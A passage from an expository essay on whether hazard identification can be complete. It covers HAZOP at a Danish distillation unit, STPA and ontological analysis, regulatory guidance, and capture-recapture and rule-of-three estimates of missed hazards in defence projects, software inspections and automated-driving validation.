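Chemical engineers have a method for generating the kind of doubts that the householder had to think up herself about her lamp. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through each pipe and vessel on a plant drawing. The team combines each quantity that matters there, such as flow or temperature, with a few guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination is a possible deviation from the design, and the team discusses what could cause it and what would follow. Ladkin traces the method to a division of the chemical company ICI in 1963.

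### Twenty-four cells

Grindsted Products, a Danish company, built a distillation unit around 1980 to separate methanol from a urethane product. A pipe carries the mixture from a storage vessel to a steam-heated kettle, where the methanol boils off. Methanol vapour is poisonous, but the greater danger is fire.

Suppose a team studies only the pipe and the kettle, with three quantities for each and four guide words. Their table has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cells and might look like this:

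| | No | More | Less | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe: flow | The kettle gets no feed | The kettle overfills | The kettle level slowly drops | Methanol vapour blows back to the storage vessel |
| Pipe: temperature | – | Liquid boils in the pipe | Product freezes in a valve | – |
| Pipe: pressure | – | A joint leaks | Air gets in | – |
| Kettle: level | Steam heats an empty kettle | Liquid spills into the column above | Part of the heated wall runs dry | – |
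| Kettle: temperature | – | The condenser can't keep up with the vapour | Residue thickens | – |
| Kettle: pressure | – | The burst disc gives way | The mixture boils too early | – |

Nine cells have a dash because the combination makes no sense or repeats a neighbouring one. The other fifteen need discussion. *Guidance on Hazards Identification* (Maragakis, Clark and colleagues, 2009) advises aviation teams to also record the combinations that yield no hazard, because an unexplained blank could mean that nobody looked.

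The study has an end point because the drawing, the quantities and the guide words are fixed. If the team adds concentration as a fourth quantity, it has 32 cells to fill. But there is no limit to what can go in a cell. The feed can stop because of a failed pump, a closed valve, a blocked pipe, an empty storage vessel, or something that nobody in the room mentions.

### What a full HAZOP left out

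Grindsted's engineers and the Risø laboratory analysed the real unit while designing it, and compared the findings from each method. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues report in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982) that a team of four, one of them a novice, went through seven "volumes" in about five hours. A volume was any space that could be closed off and where matter or energy could build up. The study led to twelve changes, including a U-shaped liquid trap to stop vapour from blowing back to the feed tank, the case in the table's reverse-flow cell.

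The printed forms seem to have helped the team find more disturbances. In an earlier HAZOP, of a reactor plant that the company never built, the team had written down causes from memory. For the distillation unit, the forms listed common causes to tick. On the vessels that the two plants had in common, the team recorded 9 potential disturbances with the old forms and 19 with the new ones. Taylor and colleagues think the list helped most towards the end of a session, when people were tired. However, the team had also practised on similar equipment before the distillation study, so experience may explain some of the gain.

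The analysts on the same project then went through the 15 steps of the operating procedure and considered ten kinds of error at each, such as acting too early, not acting, or acting on the wrong object. Taylor and colleagues credit this grid of 150 cells with 23 changes to a design that had already been through HAZOP.

The HAZOP team had missed these problems mainly because it didn't yet have the operating procedures. In a batch plant, what counts as normal changes from step to step. An open valve may be correct during filling and disastrous during boiling. The team therefore overlooked many cases in which someone opened a valve by mistake or left it open after the previous step.

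Taylor and colleagues estimated that an analyst could find about 200 significant hazard sources from the drawings. HAZOP and the study of operating errors together accounted for 99% of them. A twenty-minute session with a checklist based on some 2,000 accidents added one more, or half a percent, and the safety officer's checks brought the total to 100%.

Starting up the plant in November 1980 revealed about twenty more hazards that nobody could have found on the drawings. For example, fitters had installed the drain cocks on the kettle's steam jacket so that hot water would hit a neighbouring pipe and splash the operator. With these added to the total, the desk studies had found about 90% of the known hazards.

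These percentages are based on the hazards the team had found so far, so they assume that none were left to find, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. If another 50 hazards had come to light over the following years, the desk studies' share would have been 200 out of 270, or 74%. They call their work a "Half Term Report" and say that only several years of operation could really show how well the analysis had worked. The percentages also give a splash of hot water the same weight as a methanol fire. Taylor and colleagues define a second measure, the share of expected losses that the analysis has found, but they don't use it for these percentages.

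Their explanation of the gaps is more useful than the percentages. They call HAZOP "internally complete" in its starting points, because a team can cover every disturbance in a model of the plant that tracks mass, energy and the properties of substances. The team can then miss a disturbance only if the model leaves something out. For instance, the forms ignored height as a source of energy, so the team overlooked that methanol could run back from a raised pipe through the charging pump. The model also lacked a property of the residue, which formed a scum that kept workers from filling a drum in one go. The starting points are therefore complete only relative to the model, and the next team can use these gaps as a list of likely omissions.

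Finding a hazard also did not guarantee that anyone would deal with it. During the final checks, the engineers discovered that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time, even when the kettle held boiling methanol. They had found the same problem before, in a more general form, but the action sheet was ambiguous, the team had made partial fixes, and nobody had checked whether they were enough. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing every solution as if it were a new part of the plant.

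### Why teams miss accidents

Process hazard analysis (PHA) is the chemical industry's general name for studies such as HAZOP. *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), published by the consultancy Primatech, summarises an article by Paul Baybutt, who works there, on why such studies miss accident scenarios. Some causes are technical limits of the methods, and others are in how people behave during the sessions, including how creatively they think. The rest come from poor quality control, such as incompetent team members or too few resources.

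The earlier *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives more detail on how a study can miss accidents. Dividing a plant into sections makes the study manageable, but it also makes an accident harder to see if its causes begin in different sections. A team may copy its results from one process line to another that looks identical but lacks the first line's pressure relief. After a long discussion of one serious hazard, people may feel they have finished with that part of the plant and move on. They may also dismiss a scenario as not credible because the plant has run for years without it.

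A study with any of these flaws can still look complete on paper. Longer checklists only partly solve the problem. Baybutt mentions one with 46 pages of questions and says that using it throughout a study would exhaust the team.

Baybutt offers these reasons from experience and doesn't count how often each one occurs. He also argues, with lawsuits in mind, that an accident missing from a study does not prove that the team was negligent. That is true, but a careless team could make the same argument, so a court or a regulator would need to see what each team had covered to tell careful teams from careless ones.

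### Three analyses of one example

In 2010, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson wrote to a mailing list of safety engineers under the subject "software hazard analysis not useful?". He had applied formal analysis, which checks a mathematical description of a system, to an example in a book by Nancy Leveson. According to Ladkin, Jackson found that the book's hazard analysis was incomplete. Jan Sanders then tried the example with Ladkin's method and found features that Jackson had also missed.

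Ladkin uses this story to argue for explicit methods. It also supports his opponents, because Jackson's analysis was careful but still incomplete, and a fourth analyst might have found more. The story is weak evidence that Ladkin's method is better than Jackson's, because Ladkin doesn't say what the additional features were or whether any of them was dangerous, and he had the advantage of working on the example after two others.

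### Listing what exists

Sanders used a method that Ladkin named Ontological Hazard Analysis. The analyst writes an ontology, which is a list of the system's objects, properties and relations, and then looks for every hazard that can be expressed in those terms.

The objects for the bottom of the Grindsted kettle might be the kettle, the valve, a drum for the residue and the controller. Their properties could include the temperature of the kettle, the weight of the drum and whether the valve is open. Two relations are that the drum stands under the outlet and that the controller has signalled the valve to open. With these terms, the analyst can describe the circuit fault as "the valve is open and the controller has not signalled it to open", but she can't describe hot liquid splashing the operator, because the operator is not one of the objects.

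Deriving hazards from the vocabulary takes a separate analysis. In his 2005 article, Ladkin used HAZOP for this, applying the guide words to a written list of properties rather than to whatever the team noticed on a drawing. He also allows FMEA or fault trees. A gap in the guide words can therefore still lead to a missed hazard, though a reviewer is more likely to notice the gap.

The vocabulary itself may still be incomplete. To address this, Ladkin begins with a description so simple that people can judge it almost at a glance. The analyst then adds detail in small steps, proving each time that the new version still fits the old one.

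Ladkin had used this approach in the 1990s on a protocol for mobile phones. The simplest description of the protocol was a queue, with one operation that adds a message at the back and another that removes one from the front. His colleague Dirk Henkel then proved by hand, in about 100 pages, that the detailed design behaved like this queue. Anyone checking whether the requirements were complete therefore had to examine only the queue.

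Ladkin took a year to learn the mathematical notation, with some help, and he admits that other systems may not have such a convenient starting point. A distillation unit is one of the harder cases. Proofs can carry a requirement from a simple description to a detailed one, but they can't reveal that the residue will form a scum unless someone already knows it does. Taylor and colleagues thought analysis could hardly have predicted the scum, and they found it hard to explain even afterwards.

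### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each process. The analyst then lists the commands and considers four ways each could be unsafe. For the command to open the kettle's bottom valve, the four ways are as follows.

- The controller does not give the command when it is needed, and the residue freezes in the kettle.
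- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous, such as when the kettle holds boiling methanol.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, for example before a drum is in place.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. If the valve stays open too long, the drum overflows.

The argument that these four are complete starts from the fact that the controller either gives a command or doesn't. If it doesn't, the only possible problem is that the command was needed. If it does, the problem is either that the command was wrong for the situation or that it was right but badly timed, and bad timing must affect when the command starts or how long it lasts.

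This reasoning is sound within its scope, but it depends on how the analyst defines a command. If the valve should open fully and the controller opens it halfway, she has to count that as giving the wrong command. The circuit fault at Grindsted doesn't fit the four categories, because the valve opens without a command from the program. Leveson and Thomas deal with such faults in a later step, which covers equipment that carries out commands wrongly.

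The four categories also don't limit the situations in which a command may be unsafe. Suppose three facts matter for the bottom valve: whether a drum is in place, whether the drum has room, and whether the residue is cool enough. These facts allow eight situations, so with four categories the analyst has 32 questions about one command. If she answers them all, her analysis of that command is complete relative to those three facts.

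At Grindsted, this would have missed a problem with the drum scales. A sensor stopped the filling when the pointer passed 100 kg, but liquid left in the pipe carried the pointer to 107 kg. If the operator then pressed the button again, filling would resume and the sensor would not stop it, because the pointer was already past 100 kg. To find this hazard, the analyst would have to distinguish the weight of the drum from what the sensor registers. Adding that fourth fact would double her list to 64 questions.

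The engineers solved the problem with an interlock, a device that blocked filling unless an empty drum was in position. They later removed it because they needed an extra drum to catch drips from the pipe. An analysis that was complete with the interlock in place would then have needed another review.

### What the two sides can accept

Ladkin thinks that teams should show relative completeness, and he reports that this can work with "a bit of luck and a lot of rigor". Others think completeness is unattainable. Baybutt writes that there is no technical means of identifying every accident scenario, and that no study can include a failure mechanism that scientists have not yet discovered. Bennett, who asks engineers only for their best efforts, told a pupil that imagination was the most important attribute in his job. He expects that a system can still produce a new hazard, however thorough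 the list is.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Baybutt means absolute completeness and Ladkin means relative completeness, so both can be right about the same plant. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) argue that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness and that only a system approach can provide it. A system approach still requires someone to decide where the system ends.

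The disagreement is about what a team owes the people who rely on its work. Ladkin has the better case here, because outsiders can check whether a team has met a written criterion. A team that says it did its best might have skipped the cell for reverse flow without anyone knowing. But a written criterion is dangerous unless the team also follows his advice to describe what the criterion doesn't cover. The Grindsted HAZOP could have passed a check against its own grid and still left out most of what can go wrong when an operator forgets a valve.

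Best efforts are a sensible standard for the remaining hazards, which no grid covers. Bennett could accept this without giving up his view, since he also keeps a list of hazards and adds to it. Taylor and colleagues offer a good way to start looking for these hazards, which is to go through the limits of the analysis and ask what hazards each one leaves out and why. At Grindsted, the analysis left out repairs, maintenance and the tank that receives vented material in an emergency.

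### What regulators ask for

Under Australian law, the safety case for an offshore oil or gas facility must describe an assessment that identifies "all hazards having the potential to cause a major accident event", meaning an event that could kill several people at or near the facility. Limiting the list to major accidents shortens it but doesn't give the operator a way to prove that it is complete.

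NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), the offshore regulator's guidance on this duty, focuses on how operators should search for hazards. They should choose techniques with adequate depth, consider all operating modes, and include combinations of failures that seem highly unlikely. They should not drop a hazard because a safeguard is already in place. The law also requires them to involve the workforce in preparing the safety case. NOPSEMA expects a new search at set intervals, and also after a modification, a major accident or the discovery of a weak safeguard.

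In Europe, Maragakis and colleagues concede in voluntary guidance on EASA's website that it is very difficult to declare a search complete. They therefore recommend periodic reviews, and a new search whenever the operation, the organisation or its staff change significantly. They also advise repeating the search once a team has chosen its safety measures, in case those measures interact badly with the rest of the system, which is the same lesson the engineers at Grindsted drew from their bottom valve.

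Maragakis and colleagues warn that a structured method such as HAZOP can inhibit imagination. They want operational experts to brainstorm as well, partly to find hazards in which nothing fails. One of their examples is an alerting system that works so well that operators depend on it too much.

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) asks projects to find all credible hazards and says that no single technique is likely to be enough. A project may use only a checklist for a standard installation whose hazards have already been studied in detail, but other projects should add some form of structured brainstorming. Each project must justify in its safety case that its chosen techniques were sufficient. If the project has an independent safety auditor, the auditor should endorse each major update.

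This requirement makes the adequacy of the search a claim in the safety case, so reviewers can challenge it like any other claim. If the Grindsted engineers had claimed that their HAZOP was sufficient, a reviewer could have objected that the team had never seen the operating procedures.

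## Two contractors' hazard logs: estimating what was missed

A reviewer who doubts that a search was thorough can ask for a second search of the same system and compare the two lists. The MOD could do this when it paid two competing firms to develop proposals for the same equipment for a mobile land platform. Each firm kept a hazard log, a list of the hazards it had identified. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports how independent safety auditors compared the logs and uses the results to estimate how many hazards both firms had missed.

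The two firms were well matched. They worked from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. On three tasks related to hazard identification, one firm spent 344 hours and the other 350. An auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor compared them at the end without seeing the earlier results.

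### Deciding when two hazards are the same

Before counting the overlap, the auditors had to decide which entries described the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues sort the comparisons into four classes.

| Class | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a certain function | The same function inadvertently activated |
| 2. Different wording, same intent | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
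| 3. One entry corresponds to several, or several to several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic manuals | Human error |
| 4. No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | (nothing) |
| 4. No match | (nothing) | Inadequate ventilation |

Even the noise entries may not describe the same hazard. Contractor 1's wording covers harm to the operator, but Contractor 2's could also cover an enemy hearing the equipment and locating the soldiers who use it. Depending on how an auditor reads Contractor 2's entry, they could count one shared hazard or two hazards, one of which Contractor 1 missed.

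The entries under "human error" are harder still. An auditor could count them as one match, three, or none. Counting three would be generous to Contractor 2, which may never have thought about the manuals. Caseley and colleagues found these comparisons the most difficult, whereas an experienced engineer needed very little time for the first two classes.

The firms also disagreed about the severity of some matched hazards. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that the final auditor matched. They were three grades apart on two, which one firm rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials than the other.

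### From the overlap to an estimate

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, tag and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have tags. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

The same reasoning works for hazards. Let N be the unknown total, N1 and N2 the numbers that the two firms listed, and N12 the number on both lists. Contractor 1 found a fraction N1/N of all hazards. If Contractor 2's list is a fair sample of all hazards, Contractor 1 should have found about the same fraction of that list, so

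N12 / N2 = N1 / N, which gives N = N1 × N2 / N12.

At the midpoint, Contractor 2 had listed 33 hazards, and 22 of them, or two-thirds, were also in Contractor 1's log. Contractor 1's 45 hazards should therefore be about two-thirds of all the hazards, for an estimated total of 67.5. Together, the firms had listed 45 + 33 − 22 = 56 different hazards, so about 11.5 were missing from both logs.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) derive the same estimate in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, in a form that directly gives the number of hazards both teams missed. The formula multiplies the number only one team found by the number only the other found, then divides by the number both found. At the midpoint this is 23 × 11 / 22 = 11.5.

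The table shows the estimates at both points. The last column gives hypothetical results for a stricter final auditor who rejects five of the 35 matches.

| | Midpoint | End | End, with five matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 | 30 |
| Found by at least one firm | 56 | 46 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 | 54.7 |
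| Estimated missing from both | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Rejecting five matches roughly quadruples the estimated number of missing hazards. Each rejected match adds one to both of the numbers being multiplied and subtracts one from the divisor, so small disagreements about wording have a large effect when few hazards seem to be missing.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the logs improved because the process was maturing. By the end, each firm had found an estimated 85% to 88% of the hazards, up from 67% and 49% at the midpoint. But the estimated total at the end, 46.9, is lower than the 56 hazards the firms had already found at the midpoint. Some optional enhancements were abandoned, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the midpoint figures in the table already exclude them. The firms may have designed hazards out or merged entries, or the second auditor may have been more willing to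 accept a match. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from changing the auditor.

### Stopping when the estimate is low

A project could use the estimate as a stopping rule by setting a limit of, say, one missing hazard and searching until the estimate falls below it. With this limit, the two firms would have continued at the midpoint and stopped at the end, although the stricter auditor would have told them to keep searching.

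El-Emam and Laitenberger test a similar rule for software inspections, in which people read a document or program to find defects. A document passes if the inspectors have found a large enough share of its estimated defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger try thresholds of 57%, the average for code inspections in a literature review, and 70%, meant to represent best practice. At the midpoint the two contractors had found 56 of an estimated 67.5 hazards, or 83%, and would have passed at either threshold. A threshold that makes sense for code may be far too low for hazards, because testing can still catch a defect that inspectors miss.

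Any such limit also ignores how severe each hazard is, so an estimate of 0.9 missing hazards is not reassuring if the missing one is likely to kill someone.

The more direct benefit of the comparison was that the MOD could tell the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions, using only the list of unmatched hazards. The estimate adds information about hazards on neither list, but it depends on untested assumptions.

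### Easy hazards and shared blind spots

The derivation assumed that one firm's list was a fair sample of all hazards. This holds only if both firms search the same set of hazards and work independently, and no hazard is easier to find than another.

Hazards differ in how easy they are to find, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 50 hazards, 45 easy and 5 hard. They will have about 41 in common, almost all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. Between them the teams have found 59, so they would conclude that about two hazards are missing when the true number is 41.

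The teams in this example never spoke to each other, but teams that use the same method are still more likely to overlook the same things. Two teams using the Grindsted HAZOP forms, which ignored height as a source of energy, could have agreed on every hazard and both missed the methanol running back through the pump. The two defence contractors shared a standard and a method, so their close agreement is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks.

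Caseley and colleagues recognize the problem and describe a case in which one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20 of the same 30. The formula gives a total of 30. The first team's list may be complete, or the second team may have searched cursorily and found only the easy hazards.

Other departures from the assumptions push the estimate up. If one team concentrates on electrical hazards and the other on mechanical ones, their logs will overlap little even if together they find nearly everything. The contractors also had different designs, so a hazard from a toxic material might exist in only one of them. The other firm could not have found that hazard, but its absence from their log raises the estimate as if they had missed it. The errors for these two logs could therefore partly cancel, but there is no way to know by how much.

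Two teams are also not necessarily independent. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) describes two teams of pharmacists who analysed how medicines were dispensed at a hospital in Colombo. The teams met separately, but they had the same facilitator and had all attended the same workshop on medication safety. They listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and 69 of the 90 were reportedly common to both. Putting 69 into the formula gives a total of 29, which is fewer than either team found. Two lists can't share more items than the shorter one contains, so the 69 must include entries from both lists. Anyone using published figures this way should first check what was counted.

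### The record in software inspection

Researchers can check the accuracy of these estimates only if they know the true total, which is rarely possible for hazards. It is easier for software documents with known defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had each read requirements documents alone. The documents described a cash machine, a parking garage and ground software for satellites, and each contained between 15 and 29 known defects.

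Six to eight people had read each document, and the researchers grouped them in every possible way. Six readers, for example, make 15 pairs. For each group, the researchers used several capture-recapture models to estimate the number of defects, then compared the estimates with the true number. Some models allow for differences in readers' ability, some for differences in how hard defects are to find, and one for both.

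The models' estimates were usually too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five inspectors, the best models had a typical error of 5% to 16%. These models allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, which fits the example of the 100 hazards.

A longer study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* by Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), treats a typical error of more than 20% as too large for practical use. With three inspectors, the estimator the researchers generally recommend underestimated the number of defects by 27%. Suppose a document has 30 defects and three inspectors have found 20. An estimate 27% too low would be about 22, so the inspectors would think about two defects remained when there were ten. Briand and colleagues note that underestimates may do much more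 harm in practice than overestimates, because people stop inspecting too soon.

Capture-recapture estimates are also occasionally badly wrong. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, doubt that anyone will trust such an estimator, even if it is usually accurate. They use the data to choose between capture-recapture and a method that sorts the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a curve, and extends it to estimate how many defects nobody found. On NASA documents, this avoided the extreme errors. But the curve needs more than two searches, so it would not have helped with the two hazard logs.

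El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using two inspectors, because they ask only whether the estimate leads to the right decision. In their example, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the estimated total is 24, which is 20% too low. The inspectors therefore appear to have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. Passing the document is still correct with a threshold of 57%, but with their other threshold of 70%, the same estimate would pass a document that should have failed.

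They simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings, with varying inspectors and defects. The best estimator was Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. Using it led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which is common practice in software but a low standard. For the contractors, it gives estimates of 67.0 and 46.8, almost the same as before. It corrects for a statistical bias, but not for a blind spot that both firms share.

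Each defence firm corresponds to one inspector, although a team probably found more than one person would. Based on this record, the estimate is more useful for deciding to keep looking than for deciding to stop. A high estimate is a good reason to continue if the teams studied the same design and their hazards were matched carefully. A low estimate could mean that little is missing or that both teams missed the same hazards.

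### Planted faults and repeated failures

Some researchers have tried to estimate the number of missed faults using only one group of testers. Briand and colleagues trace the use of capture-recapture in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting known faults in a program before testing. If testers find 80% of the planted faults, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. Critics replied that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones, which would again make the estimate of remaining faults too low.

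Testers can also use repeat appearances of known faults to help estimate the total number of faults. Nayak (1988) proposed a design for this, called recapture debugging, in *Estimating Population-Size by Recapture Sampling*. In 1990 Goudie published a stopping rule for this design based on likelihood, which measures how well each possible total would explain the failures seen so far.

A simple calculation, which is not Goudie's own, illustrates the idea behind such rules. Suppose testers know of ten faults and wonder whether there is an eleventh. If every fault is equally likely to cause the next failure, the chance that an eleventh would stay hidden through 32 failures is (10/11)³², or just under 5%, so the testers might reasonably stop there. But if the eleventh fault causes failures only a hundredth as often as each of the others, the chance that it stays hidden is 97%. Nayak's model assumes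 that all faults cause failures at the same rate, and a rare fault that causes a disaster violates this assumption.

A project with only one team and no planted hazards has to rely on how often it still finds something new, as developers of automated cars do.

### Comparing HAZOP with accidents

Accident reports offer a check that doesn't depend on two teams being independent. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a 1985 dissertation, evaluated HAZOP in three ways. Caseley and colleagues give the definitions and results:

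- Reliability is the share of the hazards found by anyone in the experiment that one person or team found. It reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted events leading to possible accidents and permanent features that make accidents more likely.
- Coverage is the share of the hazards found by all the methods together that HAZOP found, counting only those it is designed to look for. It was 89%.
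- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that HAZOP found. It was 71%.

HAZOP scores better when compared with other analyses than when compared with accidents. Shared blind spots among analysts would explain this gap, but the two percentages come from different sets of hazards, and the gap may have other causes. Measuring validity against accidents is also imperfect, because a plant can close before all its hazards have caused one.

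Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a database. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55% of the causes and contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

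These figures depend on judgements about what an analysis would have found, and people who already know about an accident may overestimate it. Even so, they suggest that a large overlap between two teams' logs can be poor evidence of completeness. Two teams using the same methods could both miss 45% of the contributing factors and still agree almost perfectly on the rest.

### The two hospital teams

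We can also try the formula on the two English hospital teams, which each listed 50 failures, 17 of them shared. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 17 = 147. Since the two tables contained 83 different failures, about 64 were missing from both, and each team had found only about a third of the estimated total.

The estimate of 64 missing is very rough. A reader who counted matches more generously might have found 25, which would give an estimated total of 100, with 75 found and 25 missing. Differences in staff between the teams would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high, while failures that are easy to find would increase the overlap and make it too low. Two teams are also fewer than Briand and colleagues recommend.

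But the estimate is well above any sensible limit for stopping with either 17 or 25 matches. The omitted doses in the incident reports are independent evidence that both teams missed important failures. Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 healthcare professionals outside the teams. Only three replied, all consultants, and one pointed out that the tables left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

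## Automated driving: counting how often something new turns up

An automatic emergency brake can be free of faults and still mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car then brakes hard on an open highway, and the driver behind may hit it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", includes a similar example. It covers harm caused by gaps in a specification or by the limits of a sensor or algorithm, in systems ranging from driver assistance to fully automated cars.

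ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios one at a time. For unknown ones, the aim is to "provide an argument that the residual risk caused by these scenarios is sufficiently low", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). ISO does not ask for a complete list of unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition of the standard is current, but ISO began work on a draft revision in July 2026.

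Two definitions in that edition turn this aim into a stopping rule. An acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", such as one accident per given number of kilometres. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A team that meets its targets can stop testing even if it has not identified every hazardous scenario.

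A team may not have to calculate anything, though. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find that the ISO standard's clauses on evaluating hazards and planning tests allow purely qualitative judgements. They also note that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", so two teams could watch the same drive and count different events.

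### A thousand hours without a surprise

Suppose a test fleet drives for 1,000 hours and meets no new hazardous scenario. If such scenarios turn up independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of meeting none in n hours is e^(−rn). When r = 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller still. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. For this fleet, the bound is 3 new scenarios per 1,000 hours.

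After 1,000 hours, the bound is three new hazardous scenarios per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Someone who drives 400 hours a year could still meet one every year.

An annex to ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set validation targets. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the annex's example of a car that brakes for no reason. The benchmark is how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 500 billion km a year and have 500,000 such collisions, they average one per million km. The car must then drive 3 million km without any unintended braking.

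A car that only just fails to meet the criterion has about a 5% chance of passing the test. But a car with a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance of failing. If a car fails, the team has to start a new test. It can't drive further to make up for the event, because extensions would give cars that don't meet the criterion extra chances to pass. The team could decide in advance to tolerate one unintended braking, but it would then have to drive 4.7 million km.

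The test can be shorter if it takes into account that some unintended brakings hurt nobody. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of unintended brakings and fails to stop in 10% of those cases. Only 2% of unintended brakings then cause a collision, so the car may brake unintentionally once every 20,000 km, and 60,000 km of driving is enough. Putze and colleagues object that these percentages depend on the car being tested. In their example, a sheet of ice falls from a truck, and a car that uses highways more often is more likely to be behind the truck when this happens.

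They also point out that several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm, and propose adding up the risk from all of them. Their sum assumes that harm arises only from combinations of conditions and behaviour that someone has identified, so it is complete only relative to that list and again omits the unknown scenarios.

### Kinds seen only once

Most test fleets do see surprises, and how often each kind recurs can be used to estimate the chance of seeing a new kind. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 unusual events, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 20 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 20/1,000, or 2%.

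We can see why by picking one of the 1,000 events at random and treating it as the last to arrive. It would have been new only if no other event was of the same kind, which is true of 20 of the 1,000.

This is an estimate of how often unseen kinds of event will turn up, while capture-recapture estimates how many are missing. The 2% could come from 20 unseen kinds that each make up 0.1% of events, or from 2,000 that each make up 0.001%. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

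The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. If all pedestrians count as one kind, she is nothing new. If differences in clothing and lighting make separate kinds, nearly every pedestrian is a new kind, and the estimate will stay close to 100%.

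### Collecting every kind

A team might want to see every kind of scenario at least once. Working out how many observations this takes is known in mathematics as the coupon collector's problem. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, the first observation is always new, but once the team has seen 99 kinds, each observation has only a 1-in-100 chance of showing the missing kind, so the wait for it averages 100 observations. Adding up the average waits for all 100 kinds, 100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1, gives about 519 observations. The first 50 kinds take only about 69 of these.

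Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, adapted this to driving, where nobody knows how many types of scenario exist. They add one imaginary type to the known ones, choose how common it is, and simulate random draws until every type has come up, including the imaginary one. A team can stop collecting real scenarios when it has more than the number of draws needed in 95% of simulations and has found no new type.

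For an invented highway with 15 known types and an imaginary type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the answer is 2,991 scenarios. The rule of three gives almost the same number, 3/0.001 = 3,000, because the known types are so common that the result in effect depends only on how long the imaginary one takes to appear.

For an invented city whose rarest known types make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the number of scenarios needed rises to 46,007, even though the imaginary type is as common as before. The extra scenarios are needed to find rare types that the team already knows. If the team only wants to know whether a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios is missing, about 3,000 scenarios with nothing new would still be enough.

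Another of their examples uses real data that other researchers had sorted by hand into six types. Hauer and colleagues note that this prevents the discovery of new types. Every recording has to go into one of the six, however many recordings a team collects.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried the method on drone recordings of German highways. They trained a neural network to group 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories, then calculated how many scenarios a team would need to rule out a missing category that accounts for 1 in 1,000 scenarios.

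| Categories in use | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

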